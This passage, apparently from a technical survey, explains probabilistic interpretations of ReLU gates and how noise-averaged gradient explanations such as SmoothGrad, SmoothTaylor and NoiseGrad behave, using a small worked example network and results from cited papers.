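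The last experiment did use noise around single images. It used the search to estimate the network's average Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input) under noise at 100 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, were compared with results from 2,000 random samples. The two distributions were similar, including at the extremes. The network had 32 neurons per layer, although the text describes it as the same network as before. This result does not show that the search found most of the likely regions, because an average can be accurate even if many patterns are missing, provided the missing patterns have Jacobians similar to those found.

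### Piecewise Linear Transformation

Krapf and colleagues developed Piecewise Linear Transformation (PLT) to calculate how uncertainty in the input affects the output. PLT accepts any input distribution, whether Gaussian or not:

1. Find the linear regions that the input distribution reaches.
2. Divide each region into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
3. Divide each simplex into smaller ones of equal volume until every edge is shorter than a chosen length.
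4. Average the input density at the corners of each small simplex and multiply by its volume. This approximates the probability that the input falls inside it.
5. Apply the region's affine map to the centre of the simplex, and add the simplex's probability to the output interval that contains the result.

The method produces a histogram of the output. Adding up the probabilities of the simplices within one region would also estimate that region's probability. The method keeps the dependencies between neurons and, unlike Chaudhari and Moura's search, applies the cut-off at the region's boundaries. Krapf and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as the simplices and output intervals shrink.

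They tested PLT on 13 datasets with between 2 and 35 features. In each dataset, they marked a quarter or half of the values of the most important features as uncertain, and replaced each with a distribution of plausible values. They computed the reference results by random sampling, doubling the number of samples until the output distribution stopped changing noticeably. They measured error by the L1 distance, the total absolute difference between two densities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

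PLT had the lowest error in every test, between 0.012 and 0.304. A method that treats every neuron as an independent Gaussian had errors of 0.52 to 1.86, and one that samples from a simplified, lower-dimensional version of the network had errors of 0.10 to 1.31. A fourth method had errors as high as 22.9, which is impossible for two proper probability densities, so the comparison with that method is unreliable.

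The main obstacle to using PLT is the amount of computation it needs. Dividing each edge of a simplex into b parts creates b^d smaller simplices in d dimensions. With b = 10, two uncertain features give 100 smaller simplices, and ten features give ten billion. PLT also needs a list of regions, which grows quickly with the number of inputs. Krapf and colleagues give no running times for PLT. They describe the sampling behind their reference results as requiring an enormous amount of computation, but that amount does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

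Predicting the output's distribution may not require knowing the regions. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, replaced leaky ReLU with a linear approximation and still predicted the distribution accurately, even for large input noise. They tested this on a network that maps one polynomial function to another. The approximation gives no region probabilities, so it cannot show whether the gradient would differ from one noisy input to another.

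### When every region is unlikely

In a large network, each gate can be almost certain while every activation pattern is very unlikely. Suppose a network has 10,000 gates, and noise flips each one independently with probability 0.001. The probability that none of them flips is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

On average, ten gates flip. The original pattern is still more likely than any other, but there are about 3 × 10^33 patterns with exactly ten flipped gates. A million noisy copies of the input would reproduce the original pattern about 45 times, and almost every other pattern they produced would occur only once. The same samples would give an accurate estimate of every gate's probability.

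This also limits the pattern search, because the entropy threshold bounds the error from each gate but not the total error. Fixing one gate with an entropy of 0.011 bits adds little error, but fixing all 10,000 of them would leave a single pattern with a probability of 0.00005.

The result depends on the gates being independent. If all 10,000 always flipped together, the original pattern would have a probability of 0.999. Real gates are between these two cases because they all respond to the same input features. The probability of the exact pattern therefore has to be measured for each network.

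The distribution of data over regions suggests that inputs rarely share an exact activation pattern. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) found that in well-trained networks, the overwhelming majority of regions contained at most one training example. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) also encountered this sparsity when estimating how much an input's region reveals about its class. Sparsity is a problem for this estimate because the method counts how often each region and class occur together, which requires several inputs per region.

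For MNIST images reduced to between 10 and 20 features, networks with three layers of 25 or 50 neurons gave nearly every test image its own region. The region then identifies the image and therefore its class, so the estimate of how much information regions carry about classes approaches its maximum of 3.32 bits whether or not the network has learned anything. Standard corrections for small samples did not fix this. In a control experiment on synthetic data, a network trained on shuffled labels classified only 15.9% of test points correctly, but its regions still appeared to carry 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits about the true classes.

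Merging regions with similar linear maps helped in narrower networks, but in networks with 50 neurons per layer, the estimate stayed within 0.004 bits of the maximum even when the method merged maps that differed by up to half their average size. The method never merged regions whose last-layer gates differed, although such regions can have similar gradients at the output.

Partial agreement between patterns is more informative. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only the signs of the last hidden layer's outputs to classify images, matching each test image to the training images that shared the most signs with it. When the network was wide and deep enough, this was about as accurate as using the full network. Images of the same class had similar but not necessarily identical patterns.

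Göring and colleagues also found that reversing the signs of a random 20% of neuron outputs reduced accuracy to chance. This is a much harsher disturbance than the ten flips expected above, which affect only 0.1% of the gates. They also reversed signs regardless of the size of the output, whereas small input noise tends to flip gates whose pre-activations are near zero, so each flip changes the neuron's output only slightly.

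For large networks, estimating the probability that each gate is active is usually more practical than identifying the exact region. These probabilities can come from input noise, as in this section, or from a model that treats the gates as hidden random variables. Another option is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which does not require a list of regions.

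## Treating ReLU gates as hidden random variables

A gate can have a probability even when the input is known exactly, if a model treats the gate as a hidden variable, one that nobody observes and that must be inferred from the input. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, built a model of this kind. In it, the probability that a gate is on is sigmoid(z), where z is the pre-activation and

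sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This function rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Other methods use the same formula without the underlying model, so the meaning of their probabilities depends on the model's assumptions.

### A neuron as a choice between two clusters

A ReLU neuron with weight vector w and bias b outputs the larger of two affine functions of its input x, z = w·x + b and the constant zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk's *Mad Max* linked this choice to K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The neuron's two centres are w and the origin, and the link is exact if b = −½||w||². The first neuron of the running example meets this condition, with w = (1, 1) and b = −1, so it is on exactly when the input is closer to (1, 1) than to (0, 0).

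Most neurons have some other bias. The 2018 model covers them by allowing clusters of unequal size. It assumes that each input arises in two steps:

1. A hidden switch is on with probability π and off otherwise.
2. The input is w if the switch is on, or the origin if it is off, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each feature.

The probability π is the prior, which applies before anyone sees the input. Bayes' rule combines it with the input to give the posterior, the probability that the switch was on given x. The calculation is simplest with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "on" divided by the probability of "off". The input contributes

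½||x||² − ½||x − w||² = w·x − ½||w||²

and the prior contributes ln(π / (1 − π)). The sum equals the pre-activation w·x + b if the prior satisfies

ln(π / (1 − π)) = b + ½||w||²

With this prior, the posterior is

P(on | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The probability that the gate is on, sigmoid(z), exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is positive. Hard assignment picks the more probable state and applies its affine function, which gives ReLU. Soft assignment weights the two states' functions by their probabilities, which gives z × sigmoid(z), known as the sigmoid-gated linear unit. Switching from hard to soft assignment also turns max-pooling into softmax pooling, a weighted average that favours the largest values.

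The second neuron of the running example has w = (1, −1) and b = 0, so its prior log-odds must be 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, which gives π = sigmoid(1) = 0.731. The input (0.8, 0.7) is closer to the origin than to (1, −1), so it contributes negative log-odds, −0.9. Adding the prior log-odds gives 0.1, which equals the pre-activation, and the posterior is sigmoid(0.1) = 0.525. ReLU outputs 0.1 here, and soft assignment outputs 0.1 × 0.525 = 0.0525. With an even prior, the posterior would be only 0.289, so the gate is on in this model because of the prior.

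### A prior that comes from the weights

An earlier model, from *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016), links the bias more strictly to the data. It assumes that a hidden switch determines whether a template appears in an image patch, and that noise is then added. Choosing the most probable switch setting again gives ReLU, but the template's length determines the bias. Trained networks have no such constraint, so Patel and colleagues dropped it in a final step.

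The 2018 model keeps the probabilistic account by moving the free bias into the prior. Every ReLU neuron then fits the model exactly, whatever its weights, so the fit is not evidence that the model describes the data. According to the second neuron's model, 73.1% of inputs come from a cloud centred on (1, −1). If the real inputs were spread evenly over the unit square, none would have a negative x2 and the gate would be on for half of them, but the posterior would still be 0.525. For the same inputs, the first neuron's model says that half come from a cloud centred on (1, 1).

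Balestriero and Baraniuk also calculate the prior for a new network with zero biases and a common choice of random weights. Their formula gives probabilities of 0.62 for the on state and 0.38 for the off state, but they conclude that the prior favours the off state, which is impossible when the bias is zero.

The posterior also depends on a scale that has no effect on the network's output. If we multiply the second neuron's weights by 20 and divide its output weight by 20, the network computes the same function, with the same regions and gradients. But the pre-activation at (0.8, 0.7) is now 2, and the posterior rises from 0.525 to 0.881. *Bayesian View of Activation Patterns in ReLU Networks*, an undated note that assumes sigmoid gates from the start, first divides z by an adjustable constant. This makes the scale explicit, but the note gives no rule for choosing it.

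### Why the posterior is not a noise probability

With measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, the second gate is on with probability 0.760. If the mixture model's clusters have the same standard deviation and the prior is adjusted to keep the boundary in place, the posterior becomes sigmoid(0.1 / 0.1²) = sigmoid(10) ≈ 0.99995.

The two results differ because noise has a different role in each. Measurement noise makes the true input uncertain, so the true input may lie on the other side of the boundary. In the mixture model, the input is known and the noise is the spread of each cluster. Shrinking the clusters makes it clearer which one the input came from, so the posterior approaches 0 or 1. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe this limit as a return to hard assignment. For a general bias, the limit recovers the original ReLU only if the prior changes along with the variance.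 With the prior fixed at 0.731, the second neuron's boundary would move towards x1 − x2 = 1, halfway between the two centres, and the gate at (0.8, 0.7) would switch off.

The gate is on with probability exactly sigmoid(z) if the pre-activation has added noise with a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.81. In the example, measurement noise gives z2 a standard deviation of only 0.141. Treating 0.525 as the probability that the gate is on under measurement noise would therefore assume a standard deviation about thirteen times too large.

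### From hard gates to linear ones

Balestriero and Baraniuk place hard and soft assignment in one family. Let t be a soft gate, a value between 0 and 1 that replaces the hard gate. Its entropy is

H(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t)

For a chosen β between 0 and 1, the soft gate is the value of t that maximizes

β t z + (1 − β) H(t)

The first term favours the larger affine function, and the second favours an undecided gate. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so βz = (1 − β) ln(t / (1 − t)). Solving for t gives

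t = sigmoid(ηz), where η = β / (1 − β)

The neuron's output is then z × sigmoid(ηz). This is swish, an activation function that other researchers had found by experiment in 2017. For the second neuron, with z = 0.1, the family gives:

| β | Soft gate | Output | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Linear, z/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.0525 | Sigmoid-gated linear unit |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.0711 | Swish with η = 9 |
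| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | ReLU |

Changing β has the same effect as changing the cluster variance to 1/η and adjusting the prior to match. The derivation does not determine the best value. In the earlier experiments with swish, η usually worked best between 0 and 1, which makes the gates softer than the posterior.

In *Curvature Tuning*, Hu and Balestriero (2025) use this family to soften the ReLUs of trained networks. Soft assignment lowers a neuron's average output, which can shift the decision boundary of a deep network. To offset this, they average swish with softplus, which lies above ReLU. They report higher accuracy on new datasets, but they chose β by test-set performance, which may have inflated the gains.

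Swish is less accurate than Gaussian input noise for approximating a ReLU network around an input. *SmoothHess* (2023) compared local approximations based on each, with the amount of smoothing tuned on validation data. The approximation based on Gaussian noise had a lower error than those based on swish for every dataset and neighbourhood size tested.

### Dependence between neurons

So far, each neuron has had its own model of the input. To treat a layer as a whole, Balestriero and Baraniuk assume that the input is the sum of the weight vectors of all the neurons that are on, plus noise. With n neurons there are 2^n possible sums. The log-probability of each combination contains the term

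−½||x − (sum of the weight vectors that are on)||²

Expanding the square gives a separate contribution for each neuron and an additional term, −w_j · w_k, for every pair of neurons j and k that are both on. These pair terms make the gates dependent on each other.

For example, the neuron ReLU(x1 − 0.75) from earlier sections has a pre-activation of 0.05 at (0.8, 0.7), so its posterior is 0.512 when calculated separately. But its weight vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with each of the other two neurons' weight vectors. If both of those neurons are on, its log-odds fall to 0.05 − 2 = −1.95 and its probability to 0.125. Those two neurons' weight vectors already sum to (2, 0), and adding the third would move the sum to (3, 0), farther from the input. The most probable combination therefore has only those two neurons on, even though all three ReLU gates are on at this input and the third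 neuron's separate posterior is above 0.5.

If the weight vectors are orthogonal, their pairwise dot products are zero, so the pair terms vanish and the gates are independent given the layer's input. Choosing the most probable state of each neuron then gives the most probable combination, which replaces a search through 2^n combinations with n separate choices. The first two neurons of the example have orthogonal weight vectors, so their joint posterior for (1, 1) is 0.622 × 0.525 = 0.327, compared with 0.760 with measurement noise.

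The orthogonality condition is restrictive because a layer with d inputs can have at most d non-zero orthogonal weight vectors, so a wider layer cannot satisfy it. In a convolutional layer, the filters must either not overlap or have special weights where they do. The result also applies to only one layer at a time, and gates in different layers can still depend on each other.

In 2018, Balestriero and Baraniuk tested a training penalty that pushes weight vectors towards orthogonality. At the highest of three learning rates, it raised image-classification accuracy from 94.3% to 94.6% on SVHN, from 80.3% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.6% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100. A network with exactly orthogonal weights reached 61.2% on CIFAR-100, but it also used swish instead of ReLU, so orthogonality may not explain the whole gain. Higher accuracy also does not show that the posteriors are correct, since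 orthogonal weights could help training for other reasons.

### Gates that a network learns to sample

Random gates can also represent uncertainty about the right output. Dauphin and Grangier (2015), in *Predicting Distributions with Linearizing Belief Networks*, designed networks for tasks with several valid answers, such as predicting a person's facial expressions from an average picture of their face. An ordinary network trained to minimize squared error tends to output a blurry average of the answers. In a linearizing belief network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum, and a random gate passes or blocks it. A second, smaller network sets the gate probabilities. Training adjusts both networks so that repeated samples reproduce the range of correct outputs.

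If each gate is open with probability sigmoid(z), always choosing the more likely state gives a ReLU network. Sampling the gates instead makes the example network at (0.8, 0.7) use the gates (0, 1) with probability 0.378 × 0.525 = 0.198 and output −0.2, although the input lies outside that region. Unlike measurement noise, sampling changes the gates without moving the input. With one hidden layer, replacing each gate by its probability gives the exact mean output, which is 0.206 in the example. This generally fails in deeper networks because later gates depend on earlier ones.

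On faces of people who were not in the training data, the network had an average log-likelihood of 2,691, compared with 2,250 for the best competing method. It also learned to remove noise from images, producing a range of possible originals when the noise was heavy. It learned to give a single answer when the noise was lighter because, according to Dauphin and Grangier, there was little doubt about the original. The gate probabilities therefore reflect ambiguity in the task, and a gate could be certain even when the input is close to a region boundary.

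### Gates that match firing rates

*Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses random gates to summarize training data, so that the average difference between two networks' outputs on that data can be estimated without storing the data. A network that learns several tasks in sequence can use this estimate to avoid forgetting the earlier ones. The paper's Bernoulli Gated Linear Network replaces every gate with an independent random variable that is on as often as the original gate was on in the last pass through the training data.

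This probability describes a dataset and is the same for every input. Suppose the example network's inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. The two boundaries are the square's diagonals, so the model correctly gives each gate a rate of 0.5 and each pattern a probability of 0.25. But the model also treats each gate as independent of its own pre-activation. Since z2 averages zero over the square, the neuron's average output under the model is 0.5 × 0 = 0, while the true average of ReLU(z2) is 1/6.

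Dhawan and colleagues tested this simplification on networks trained on CIFAR-100 divided into successive tasks. Replacing the actual gates with random ones lowered average accuracy from 78.3% to 73.3% when the method kept some real inputs, and from 75.6% to 72.4% when it drew inputs from a fitted Gaussian instead. Using separate gate rates and input distributions for each class raised the 72.4% to 74.0%.

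### A membership score for regions

Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, uses sigmoid gates to score how strongly an input belongs to a region. The aim was to average a measure of the network's sensitivity over regions whose volumes are impractical to compute. For a given activation pattern, the score is the product of sigmoid(z) for each neuron that is on and 1 − sigmoid(z) for each that is off, where z is the neuron's pre-activation. This assumes that each gate depends only on its own pre-activation and that its log-odds of being on equal z.

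Daroczy notes that an input outside a region can have a higher score for that region than an input inside it. In the running example, (0.8, 0.7) is inside the region (1, 1) and has a score of 0.327. The input (2, 2.1) is outside the region because its z2 is −0.1, but its z1 is 3.1, so its score for the region is 0.957 × 0.475 = 0.455. The large z1 more than offsets the negative z2. For any single input, however, the highest-scoring pattern is the correct one unless a pre-activation is exactly zero.

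The score can also be positive for patterns that never occur. In the extended example, the third neuron is never on while the first is off. Yet at (0.8, 0.7), where z3 is 0.1, the two patterns with the third neuron on and the first off have a total score of 0.378 × 0.525 = 0.198. As with noise probabilities, even the correct pattern can have a tiny score in a large network.

Daroczy used the score to predict the test performance of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Of three methods, the score had the lowest error when predicting loss and the highest error when predicting accuracy. All three performed similarly, so the experiment provides little support for interpreting the score as a probability.

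### What each gate probability means

Randomness can also come from the network's parameters. Patel and Montúfar's local complexity, for example, uses noise in the biases and a fixed input. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second gate is on with probability Φ(0.1 / 0.1) = 0.841. The table compares this with the other meanings of a gate probability for the same gate and input. The value for input noise follows from the stated input distribution, as in Chaudhari and Moura's work.

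| Model | What is random | Question the probability answers | Second gate at (0.8, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, standard deviation 0.1 | The input | How likely is the gate to be on at the true input? | 0.760 |
| Parameter noise, standard deviation 0.1 | The biases | How likely is the gate to be on if the network is slightly different? | 0.841 |
| Mixture model | The gate, and the noise around its cluster's centre | Which of two assumed clusters did this known input come from? | 0.525 |
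| Linearizing belief network | The gate, sampled for each prediction | How often should the gate be on to reproduce the range of correct outputs? | Set by training |
| Bernoulli Gated Linear Network | The data point | For what share of the training inputs is the gate on? | 0.5 for inputs spread evenly over the unit square |
| Membership score | The gate, by assumption | How well does the pre-activation agree with the gate being on? | 0.525 |

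## Averaging explanations over many regions

If noise could put an input in any of several regions, an explanation can average the gradients of those regions. The noise-averaged gradient is the mean of the network's input gradient over noisy copies of an input. Since the gradient is constant within a region, the mean depends only on how likely each region is:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = sum over g of P(g) × a_g

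Here E is the average over the noise ε, P(g) is the region distribution, and a_g contains the weights of the local affine map for the activation pattern g. At (0.8, 0.7), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, the two likely regions give

0.760 × (−1, 3) + 0.240 × (1, 1) = (−0.52, 2.52)

The other two regions change this by less than 0.001.

The path formula gives the same mean if it weights each route by the probability that all its neurons are on together. With one hidden layer, each route has a single neuron, so the gate probabilities are enough, but deeper networks need joint probabilities. If the extended example network outputs ReLU(z3), its mean gradient at (0.8, 0.7) is about (−0.15, 1.39). Multiplying the gate probabilities as if they were independent would give −0.32 for x1, more than twice the correct size.

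### The gradient of a smoothed network

The mean gradient is also the ordinary gradient of a different function, the network's average output under noise:

F(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

A small step in x moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the change in F is the average change in f over the copies. Dividing by the length of the step and letting it shrink to zero gives ∇F(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]. This is valid because the slopes of f are bounded and a noisy copy lands exactly on a boundary with probability zero. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states the result in terms of convolution, which here means averaging the network's outputs around each input with Gaussian weights.

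For one hidden layer, F has a simple formula. If a neuron's pre-activation has mean z and standard deviation s, its average output is zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The derivative of this average with respect to z is Φ(z/s), the gate probability. At (0.8, 0.7), F is 0.26, while the network's actual output is 0.3.

F has no kinks, so its gradient changes gradually. Between (0.8, 0.7) and (0.74, 0.76), the network's score for x1 jumps from −1 to 1, but the averaged score rises only from −0.52 to 0.11. The averaged score still changes sign because the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the second neuron's boundary. Halving the noise doubles the maximum rate at which the averaged scores can change.

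### SmoothGrad

Image classifiers have too many regions to list, but sampling can estimate the mean explanation without identifying any of them. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise to n copies of an image, computes the gradient of a class score for each copy, and averages the gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues wanted to explain why gradient maps of images look noisy. They moved an image in small steps towards a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. All the images along the way looked the same to a person and the network classified them correctly, yet the derivatives with respect to a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They concluded that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point.

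Smilkov et al. (2017) recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. In the running example, the score for x1 has a standard deviation of 0.85, so an average over 50 samples has a standard error of 0.85/√50 = 0.12. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 7,300 samples. The number of features does not affect the error of any one score.

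The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on uniform backgrounds. They acknowledged that the noisy maps may accurately reflect how the network works, and that SmoothGrad may sharpen maps for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

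Noise of the recommended size also moves an image a long way. For a colour image with 268,203 features and values between 0 and 1, 10% noise gives a typical displacement of about 52. Hanin and Rolnick measured a mean distance to a boundary of less than 0.01, although their networks and images were much smaller. The region containing the original image therefore probably has almost no weight in that image's SmoothGrad map.

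### What the mean hides

No region of the running example has the mean gradient, (−0.52, 2.52). A small increase in x1 lowers the output by an equal amount in 76% of draws and raises it by an equal amount in 24%. A feature whose score is −0.52 in every draw would have the same mean. More samples would make the mean more precise, but the score for x1 would still be positive in 24% of draws.

| Summary at (0.8, 0.7) | x1 | x2 |
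|---|---|---|
| Gradient without noise | −1 | 3 |
| Mean | −0.52 | 2.52 |
| Standard deviation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Probability of a positive score | 0.24 | More than 0.999 |

The percentiles and the probability of a positive score show that only the score for x1 has an uncertain sign. The standard deviation does not show this, because it is the same for both features. All three can be computed from the same samples. With 50 samples, the estimated probability of 0.24 has a standard error of 0.06.

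Many heat maps show only the absolute value of a score, so it also matters whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. For x1, the absolute value of the mean score is 0.52, but the mean of the absolute values is 1.00, because x1 has an effect in almost every draw and effects of opposite sign cancel in the mean score. A feature that strongly affects the output in every region can therefore look unimportant in a heat map of mean scores.

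### Choosing the noise scale

The noise scale determines which regions enter the average. In the running example, the mean gradient at (0.8, 0.7) changes as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.84 | 2.84 |
| 0.1 | −0.52 | 2.52 |
| 0.3 | −0.31 | 2.07 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 1.69 |
| Limit of very large noise | −0.50 | 1.50 |

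With little noise, almost every copy stays in the original region, so the average is nearly that region's gradient. As the noise becomes very large, the average approaches the same values for every input and no longer explains any particular prediction.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tested noise scales from 0.0001 to 2 on two image classifiers. Their method, SmoothTaylor, avoids choosing one baseline by comparing the input x with many noisy copies z. The score for feature i is the average of

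(x_i − z_i) × (partial derivative of f with respect to feature i at z)

They explained 1,000 ImageNet images and measured each map in two ways. For the first measure, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of 15 by 15 pixels with random pixels, one square at a time, and calculated the area under the curve of the falling class score. A smaller area means that the map found more influential pixels. The second measure is the difference between neighbouring pixels' scores, so a lower value means a smoother map. The results below are for 100 samples per image:

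| Noise scale | Perturbation area, DenseNet-121 | Perturbation area, ResNet-152 | Roughness, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 | 1.19 |

Scales of 0.3 to 0.5 worked best at finding influential pixels. Goh and colleagues attribute the poor results at small scales to copies staying in the input's linear region, where they all have the same gradient and averaging changes nothing. At large scales, the copies are too far away for a linear approximation to be very informative about the input. They did not count the regions that the copies reached, so the explanation for small scales remains untested.

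SmoothTaylor also has a problem when all its samples fall in one region. The gradient is constant there and the differences x_i − z_i average to zero, so the scores tend to zero as the number of samples grows. Any nonzero scores are sampling error. More generally, with Gaussian noise, the expected score for feature i is −σ² times the rate at which the mean gradient's i-th entry changes with x_i. In the running example, this gives 0.044 for both features, although their mean gradients are −0.52 and 2.52. The best noise scale for SmoothTaylor may therefore differ from the best one for SmoothGrad, which returns the region's gradient when the noise is small.

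Because region sizes vary, Goh and colleagues also searched for a separate noise scale for each image. This reduced the perturbation area to 19.55 for DenseNet-121 and 19.30 for ResNet-152. But the search minimized the same area they used to judge the result, which favours the adaptive method.

Large noise also produces inputs with pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these samples, and reports that they make up as much as 12.6% of the total. For a completely black pixel, half of all Gaussian samples are below the minimum valid value. The network's gradients at such inputs describe regions that cannot contain a real image.

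When the noise represents measurement error, the size of that error determines the noise scale. The 10% to 20% rule selects maps that look clear, so the resulting spread of scores does not measure uncertainty about a real input.

### When small noise shows no uncertainty

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, measured how much explanations vary under Gaussian input noise. For each noise level, they averaged the variances of the explanation's scores and divided the result by the squared length of the original explanation. They compared this with a first-order estimate, which treats the explanation as a linear function of the input. They tested a small ReLU network that predicts cars' fuel consumption from nine features, and a convolutional network for MNIST digits.

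On the car data, both the measured and the estimated uncertainty of plain gradient explanations were close to zero for small noise. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that the gradient was constant for small changes, as it is inside a linear region. Likewise, at (0.8, 0.7) in the running example, noise of 0.02 flips the second gate in only 0.02% of draws, but noise of 0.1 flips it in 24%. The first-order estimate is zero at every noise level, because the gradient's derivative is zero inside the region. A measured uncertainty near zero therefore means only that the noise rarely crosses a boundary, and larger noise could still reverse a score.

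The uncertainty of gradient times input, by contrast, grew in proportion to the variance of the noise on the same data, as the estimate predicted. Inside a region the weights stay fixed, but the noise still changes the feature values that multiply them.

On MNIST, the uncertainty of the gradient methods stayed equally high as the noise shrank to a standard deviation of 0.000001. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute this to saturation caused by ReLU, and the plateau disappeared when they removed the activation. But for an input strictly inside a region, the variance must approach zero once the noise is much smaller than the margin, so the plateau suggests that the images lay on or extremely close to a boundary. In the running example, (0.7, 0.7) is on the second neuron's boundary, so any noise turns the gate on in half of the draws, and the score for x1 is −1 or 1. Digit images might lie on boundaries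 because of their black backgrounds. Where every pixel under a filter is zero, the filter's pre-activation equals its bias, so a filter with zero bias is exactly at its switching point. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Noise in the weights

Input noise leaves the network's regions in place and moves the input among them. Noise in a hidden layer's weights moves the region boundaries and changes the affine maps. Noise in the output weights changes only the affine maps, because no gate depends on those weights. Chiaburu and colleagues added noise only to the final layer's weights, and the uncertainty of every explanation method grew as the first-order estimate predicted. The estimate is exact for the gradient of an output score, because that gradient is linear in these weights when the gates are fixed.

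*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each of a network's weights by an independent Gaussian factor with mean 1 and averages the resulting explanations. In the running example, if the biases stay fixed, factors with a standard deviation of 0.2 turn the second gate on with probability 0.68 at (0.8, 0.7), and the mean gradient is about (−0.48, 2.26).

NoiseGrad came from a hypothesis about SmoothGrad. Bykov and colleagues found that 10% to 20% input noise often moves an image across the decision boundary, and suggested that SmoothGrad's average picks up a strong signal there. NoiseGrad instead moves the boundary to the image by adding noise to the network's weights. They set the noise level by increasing it until the network's accuracy above chance falls by about 5%. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, this means a drop to 86%. Their combined method, FusionGrad,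 adds noise to both the input and the weights, each at half the level used alone.

In a toy experiment comparing the two kinds of noise, SmoothGrad's average was constant in areas where the network's gradient was constant, while NoiseGrad's varied slightly from point to point.

They then compared the methods on 256 images of handwritten digits placed on random photographs. The photographs contained no information about the digit, so a good explanation should highlight the digit itself.

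| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

FusionGrad's explanations were about five times less sensitive than the gradient's. Averaging directly causes part of this reduction, and a map that never changed would score perfectly on sensitivity. Faithfulness, which measures whether the scores predict how the output changes when pixels are altered, improved much less. SmoothGrad alone achieved most of the improvement in localization. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats all three noise methods in a single mathematical framework.

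### Distributions over trained networks

NoiseGrad sets its weight noise by a rule of thumb. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior distribution over its weights, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data well and agree with prior assumptions. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) draws many networks from an approximate posterior and explains the same input with each one, producing a distribution of explanations.

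They prove that for ReLU networks the average of these gradients equals the gradient of the average output, except on a set of inputs with zero volume. As with input noise, this holds because differentiation is linear, so it can take place before or after averaging. Their result also covers Integrated Gradients and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes an output score backwards through the layers. A program can therefore explain an average of 100 networks one network at a time, without holding them all in memory. However, the gradients must be of the same quantity as the average being explained, so averaging the gradients of class scores does not explain an average of softmax probabilities.

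Because an average can hide disagreement between the networks, Bykov and colleagues also calculate percentiles for each pixel. The 5th percentile, which they call the intersection, is positive only where at least 95% of the networks give a positive score. The 95th percentile, the union, also includes pixels that get positive scores from only a few networks. They also group similar explanations, and found seven groups of gradient maps for one image of trousers, but they do not claim that these groups correspond to separate peaks of the posterior.

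To test the summaries, they trained an ensemble of 100 small convolutional networks on digits with photographic backgrounds and explained predictions for 10,000 test images. They calculated the AUC, here the probability that a random digit pixel scores above a random background pixel, and the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit.

| Summary | AUC | Share of positive relevance on the digit |
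|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The average was no better than random scores at ranking digit pixels above background pixels. The 95th percentile ranked them well, but its AUC is hard to interpret. If scores vary more on the digit than on the background, high percentiles will be higher on the digit and low percentiles lower, even if the networks disagree about the sign. The AUC of 0.16 for the 5th percentile fits this pattern. A high 95th percentile therefore does not show that the networks agree.

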